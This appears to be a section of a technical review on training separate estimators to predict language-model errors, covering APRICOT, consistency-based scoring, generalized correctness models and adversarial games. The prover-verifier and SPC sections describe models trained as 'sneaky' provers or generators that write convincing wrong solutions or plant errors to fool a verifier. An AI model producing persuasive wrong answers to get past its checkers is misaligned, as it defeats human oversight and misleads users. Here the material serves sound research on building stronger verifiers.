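An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so its softmax confidence is a single number. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole answer, but this depends on the answer's length and wording as well as its content. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a likelihood of only 0.60. Wording matters because a model can split its probability between versions of the same answer. Asked which country Normandy is in, a model might give "France" a probability of 0.40, "In France" 0.30 and "Denmark" 0.30. The two correct versions total 0.70, but neither gets more than 0.40.

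Free-text answers also need a grader to decide which are right. The grader can be a program that checks a final number, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, or another language model that sees the reference answer. Each grading mistake becomes a wrong training label. Suppose the primary model gets 1,900 of 2,000 questions right and the grader misjudges 3% of both right and wrong answers. The grader then marks 57 right answers and 97 of the 100 wrong answers as wrong, so 37% of the answers labeled wrong in the training data are actually right. This share grows as the primary model gets better.

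### Predicting accuracy on similar questions

In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) train an estimator called APRICOT that needs only text. The estimator is a language model much smaller than the primary model. Its input is the question and the primary model's answer, optionally with the primary model's written reasoning or the confidence it gives when asked.

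The training target comes from groups of similar questions:

1. A separate network turns each question into a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the questions whose numbers lie close together.
3. The target for each question is the share of its group that the primary model answered correctly.

If the primary model is right on two of three questions about French kings, the target for all three is 0.67. Like TCP, this target is graded, but it doesn't require the model's probabilities. Its weakness is that right and wrong answers within a group have the same target, so Ulmer and colleagues also trained a version on right/wrong targets.

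They tested APRICOT on Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and on GPT-3.5, which they treated as a black box. TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions, and CoQA asks about a passage that the model can read. Each estimator trained on about 12,000 questions. The table gives AUROC:

| Trust score | Vicuna, TriviaQA | Vicuna, CoQA | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
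| Likelihood of the answer, adjusted for length | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Confidence the model states, in percent | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| APRICOT, right/wrong targets | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| APRICOT, group accuracy | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

With group accuracy as the target, APRICOT beats the answer's likelihood in every column, by 0.03 to 0.13. These two models' stated confidence is barely better than chance in three of the four columns. Group accuracy is a better target than right/wrong labels on TriviaQA and equally good on CoQA.

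APRICOT could predict errors fairly well from the question alone, so it partly learns which topics are hard for the primary model. Adding the answer improved the results, and adding written reasoning improved them further.

Group accuracy also gave better calibrated scores than right/wrong targets. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between the score and the share of right answers in each bin. The ECE was 0.02 to 0.09 for group accuracy and 0.13 to 0.16 for right/wrong targets. This comparison is a little unfair because Ulmer and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer kind of answer in the right/wrong version, and Luo and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet showed that such weights shift all the scores.

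Ulmer and colleagues name distribution shift as a limitation, and their main experiments don't test it.

### Asking the same question in different ways

A model that doesn't know an answer often gives a different one each time. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, turn this variation into a trust score. They ask each question several times as it stands, then alter the text in four ways that should leave the answer unchanged:

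- translate it into French and back
- reorder sentences that contain names
- repeat one of those sentences
- remove common words such as "the" and "are"

The method collects five answers to the original question and five to each altered version. From each set of five, it computes two features, the number of different meanings and the average word overlap. For example, the answers "France", "France", "In France", "Denmark" and "France" have two different meanings. Another feature measures whether one part of a long answer contradicts another. Logistic regression then learns from 1,000 graded questions how to combine these features into a probability that the answer is right.

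The table gives the AUROC for detecting GPT-4's errors on four sets of questions. The first column of results shows the best of seven scores that need no training. On all four sets, this was GPT-4's stated confidence, averaged over five requests. The last column shows the results for an estimator trained on the answers of a different model, Llama 2.

| Questions | Best untrained score | Trained on GPT-4's answers | Trained on Llama 2's answers |
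|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| SQuAD | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| CoQA | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Natural Questions | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Training improved on GPT-4's stated confidence by 0.02 to 0.05. It improved on Llama 2's untrained scores, which were much worse, by 0.09 to 0.14. Risk Advisor showed the same pattern on image and census data.

An estimator trained on one language model's answers also works on another's. Four sets of questions and four primary models give 48 ways to move an estimator to a different model. The moved estimator's AUROC was more than 0.04 below that of an estimator trained on the new model in only three of these cases, and never more than 0.08 below. Pedapati and colleagues expect moving to a different dataset to be harder, partly because only some datasets supply a passage to read.

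The method did poorly on summaries by one model, BART, with an AUROC of 0.57 on both sets of news articles, slightly below the best untrained score.

The grader is the weakest part of these experiments. It marks an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference answer is above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wrong answer "11th and 12th centuries" would easily pass against the reference "10th and 11th centuries", while the correct answer "the French Republic" would fail against "France". The features also measure word overlap, so the estimator may partly learn which answers tend to match a reference in wording. The published AUROCs can't be used to check for this, because they rely on the same grader.

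The method also takes a lot of compute, since each trust score requires about 25 answers from the primary model. Collecting three answers per alteration instead of five lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses less compute by training logistic regression or a random forest on existing uncertainty scores, without further calls to the language model. The resulting predictor was competitive even without the compute-heavy features that compare meanings. This approach still needs a separate classifier for each dataset.

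### Does a model predict its own errors best?

Access to the primary model's internal features helped a lot in some of the image experiments. ObsNet did worse than softmax confidence when it lacked those features. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model has a similar advantage when it predicts its own errors.

They fine-tuned language models as trust estimators. The estimator is given the question and the primary model's name and full answer, followed by an instruction to say "yes" or "no" as to whether the answer is correct. The trust score is the probability of "yes". A judge model with access to the reference answers supplied about 10,000 labels for each primary model and dataset.

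In the first experiment, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each learned to predict both models' errors on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Qwen was better at predicting Llama's errors than Llama was. But Qwen also got more questions right, 83.5% against 78.3%, so it may have recognized more wrong answers because it knew the right ones. Xiao and colleagues therefore hid the answers, so each model had to predict success from the question alone. The two then did about equally well, at 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen, and neither had an advantage in predicting its own errors.

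The second result is less convincing than the first. Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right, so an estimator that always predicted success for Llama would be right about as often as these two estimators. Their equal accuracy may only mean that neither learned much from the question. The first result suggests that knowing the subject matters more than any special access a model has to its own errors.

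If a model has little advantage on its own errors, one estimator could serve many primary models. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the answers of eight models and compared this general estimator with specific ones, each trained on a single primary model. The table gives AUROC on MMLU:

| Primary model | In the general estimator's training data? | Primary model's own "yes" probability, untrained | Specific estimator | General estimator |
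|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Yes | 0.584 | – | 0.849 |
| Gemma3-27B | Yes | – | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini | No | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The general estimator does at least as well as the specific ones, even for two models whose answers it never trained on. It also assesses answers from Llama3-70B, a model almost nine times its size, far better than Llama's own untrained score does. For Qwen3-32B, whose own score is already good, the gain is only 0.016. Part of the general estimator's lead over the specific ones may come from its training set, which had as many examples as those of eight specific estimators combined.

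After training on MMLU, the general estimator ranked TriviaQA answers as well as an estimator trained on TriviaQA itself (AUROC 0.896 and 0.895), but its scores were less well calibrated. Its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023, so its scores were off by about ten percentage points on average. A threshold chosen on MMLU questions could therefore accept many more errors on TriviaQA than intended. Adjusting the scores with 5% of the TriviaQA data, or about 700 graded answers, lowered the ECE to 0.031.

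The estimator works almost as well without information about which model gave the answer. In a version given only the question and the chosen letter, removing the primary model's name from the training data lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Much of the estimator's skill seems to come from working out the right answer itself. Xiao and colleagues point out that this may be less true for questions beyond the estimator's own knowledge.

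Engineers who run the primary model themselves could instead train a probe on its internal activity. Xiao and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether a probe would do better, because they fine-tuned whole models to answer "yes" or "no". The probes in *Legible Failures* still worked when the wording changed, but the task stayed the same, so those tests don't show whether a probe trained on trivia would work on computer code.

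### Learning from solutions written to mislead

The fast gradient sign method changes each color value by a tiny step, but there is no equally small step from one word to another, so in adversarial supervision for language models, a second language model can write the misleading text instead. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the model that writes solutions the prover and the trust estimator the verifier. The game is mainly meant to make the prover's solutions easier to check, but it also trains the verifier.

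The problems are grade-school math with known answers, so a program can grade every solution. The prover has two roles, and its prompt specifies which one to play. The helpful role earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do. One round has three steps:

1. **Train the verifier.** It starts from the same initial weights in every round and learns from right and wrong solutions by the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
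2. **Train the prover.** The verifier stays frozen and scores the prover's solutions to a separate set of problems. The prover learns to raise its reward in both roles.
3. **Add the new attacks.** Training usually stops once wrong solutions from the sneaky role score as high as right ones from the helpful role. Solutions from this prover join the verifier's training data for the next round.

The verifier's loss compares a right and a wrong solution to the same problem:

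−log σ(score of right solution − score of wrong solution)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the right solution scores 1 and the wrong one 2, the loss is 1.31. With the scores swapped, it is 0.31. (The published formula lacks the minus sign. It also includes a penalty that keeps scores close to zero.)

The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for that problem and role. Suppose four sneaky solutions score 2, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.5, and only the first is wrong. The first is 1.5 above average and wrong, as a sneaky solution should be, so its reward is 1.5. The second is 0.5 above average but correct, so its reward is −0.5. The other two are below average and get −1 each.

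To measure the verifier's progress, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers purely to fool it and counted the training steps until they succeeded. The number of steps generally rose from round to round. When the verifier used a hundredth of the prover's computing power in training, after the first round no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it used a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack worked until the fifth round.

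They also gave the verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to a problem and checked whether the highest-scoring one was right. With one right and one wrong solution, this measures AUROC within a single problem. Accuracy rose over the rounds, but each verifier judged solutions by the helpful prover from its own round, and those solutions had become easier to check, so the improvement can't be credited to the verifier alone.

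The game worked only for some sizes of verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two had equal power, the verifier didn't become harder to fool in later rounds, perhaps because a prover of similar ability can more easily anticipate its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that other training settings would have fixed both problems.

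The choice of reward also mattered. When every solution that didn't fit its role got the same low reward, the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could separate them without checking the math. Similarly, estimators for images can learn to recognize the traces of an attack.

The primary model changes during training, as it does in the game with the gambler network. The helpful prover ended up less accurate than one trained only for correctness. The experiments cover one set of math problems and don't show how well the verifier would work on another subject or on answers from a model that has already finished training.

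### Planting an error in a single step

A verifier of whole solutions can't point out where the reasoning went wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, train a critic to judge one step at a time. Its opponent, the sneaky generator, rewrites correct steps so that they contain an error. Both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and first learn their roles from PRM800K, a collection of math solutions in which people marked each step as right or wrong. The game then goes as follows:

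1. Several other language models solve math problems step by step.
2. The sneaky generator takes a random step from a correct solution, picks one of five types of error and rewrites the step.
3. The model that wrote the solution completes it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does.
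4. The critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and the altered step, then writes a short critique with a verdict. If it catches the error, it gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.
5. Both models train on the results.

The critic's training data also includes unaltered steps, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything.

The third step replaces a human grader, but it measures how much a change harms the solver's results instead of whether the step is true. If the solver notices a false step and repairs it, that step doesn't count as an error. A true but unhelpful step could count as one if it always misleads the solver. The strict thresholds reduce such mistakes but also discard many altered steps.

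Chen and colleagues found that the generator and critic learned more when they were evenly matched. The generator started out weaker and fell further behind during the first round of training. For the second round, the researchers therefore had the trained generator play against the earlier, untrained critic, and used those games to train the newer critic.

During training, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench and from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K. A model of the same size trained to imitate the reasoning model R1 scored 71.4% on PRM800K. People labeled the steps in both tests, so the improvement isn't limited to errors the generator planted. This improvement is the closest parallel to SuperMentor's results on unaltered images. However, these figures don't separate the effect of having an opponent from that of more training.

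The critic is also useful while a model is still solving a problem. When the critic rejected a step, the solver discarded it and tried again, which improved results on two sets of math problems for three different solvers.

*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) uses a related game to train the model that solves the problems, rather than a separate checker. The paper tests four abilities, including finding wrong steps.

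### Which image results have a counterpart?

The table compares the main findings on image models with these studies of language models:

| Finding on image models | Tested with language models? |
|---|---|
| A second network helps most when the primary model's own score is poor | Yes. Pedapati and colleagues found larger gains for Llama 2 than for GPT-4 |
| Graded targets can work better than right/wrong targets | Yes. Ulmer and colleagues found an improvement on one of two datasets |
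| An estimator trained on one primary model works on another | Yes. Xiao and colleagues found no loss on two unseen models |
| Ranking gets worse when the data change | In part. It held up in the one change of dataset tested, but calibration didn't |
| Artificial failures can help an estimator find ordinary ones | In part. Chen and colleagues tested this for steps in math solutions |
| Training against attacks on the trust score gives limited protection | In part. Kirchner and colleagues found that fooling the verifier took longer, but they tried only a few kinds of attack |
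| Some kinds of failure teach an estimator more than others | No |
| A discriminator can make trust scores look alike in two settings | No |

The two gaps at the bottom concern adversarial supervision. None of these language studies repeats Han and Zhang's comparison of ordinary, corrupted and attacked training inputs, and none uses a discriminator to align trust scores between subjects, as ConDA does between settings.

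The adversarial experiments also cover only math, where a program can check the final answer. The guessing rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol come from factual questions, and for those, APRICOT and the other correctness predictors learned only from ordinary answers. The primary models in those experiments are much older than Astra and Sol. Models' stated confidence seems to have improved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and if it has kept improving in newer models, a second network may have less to add.
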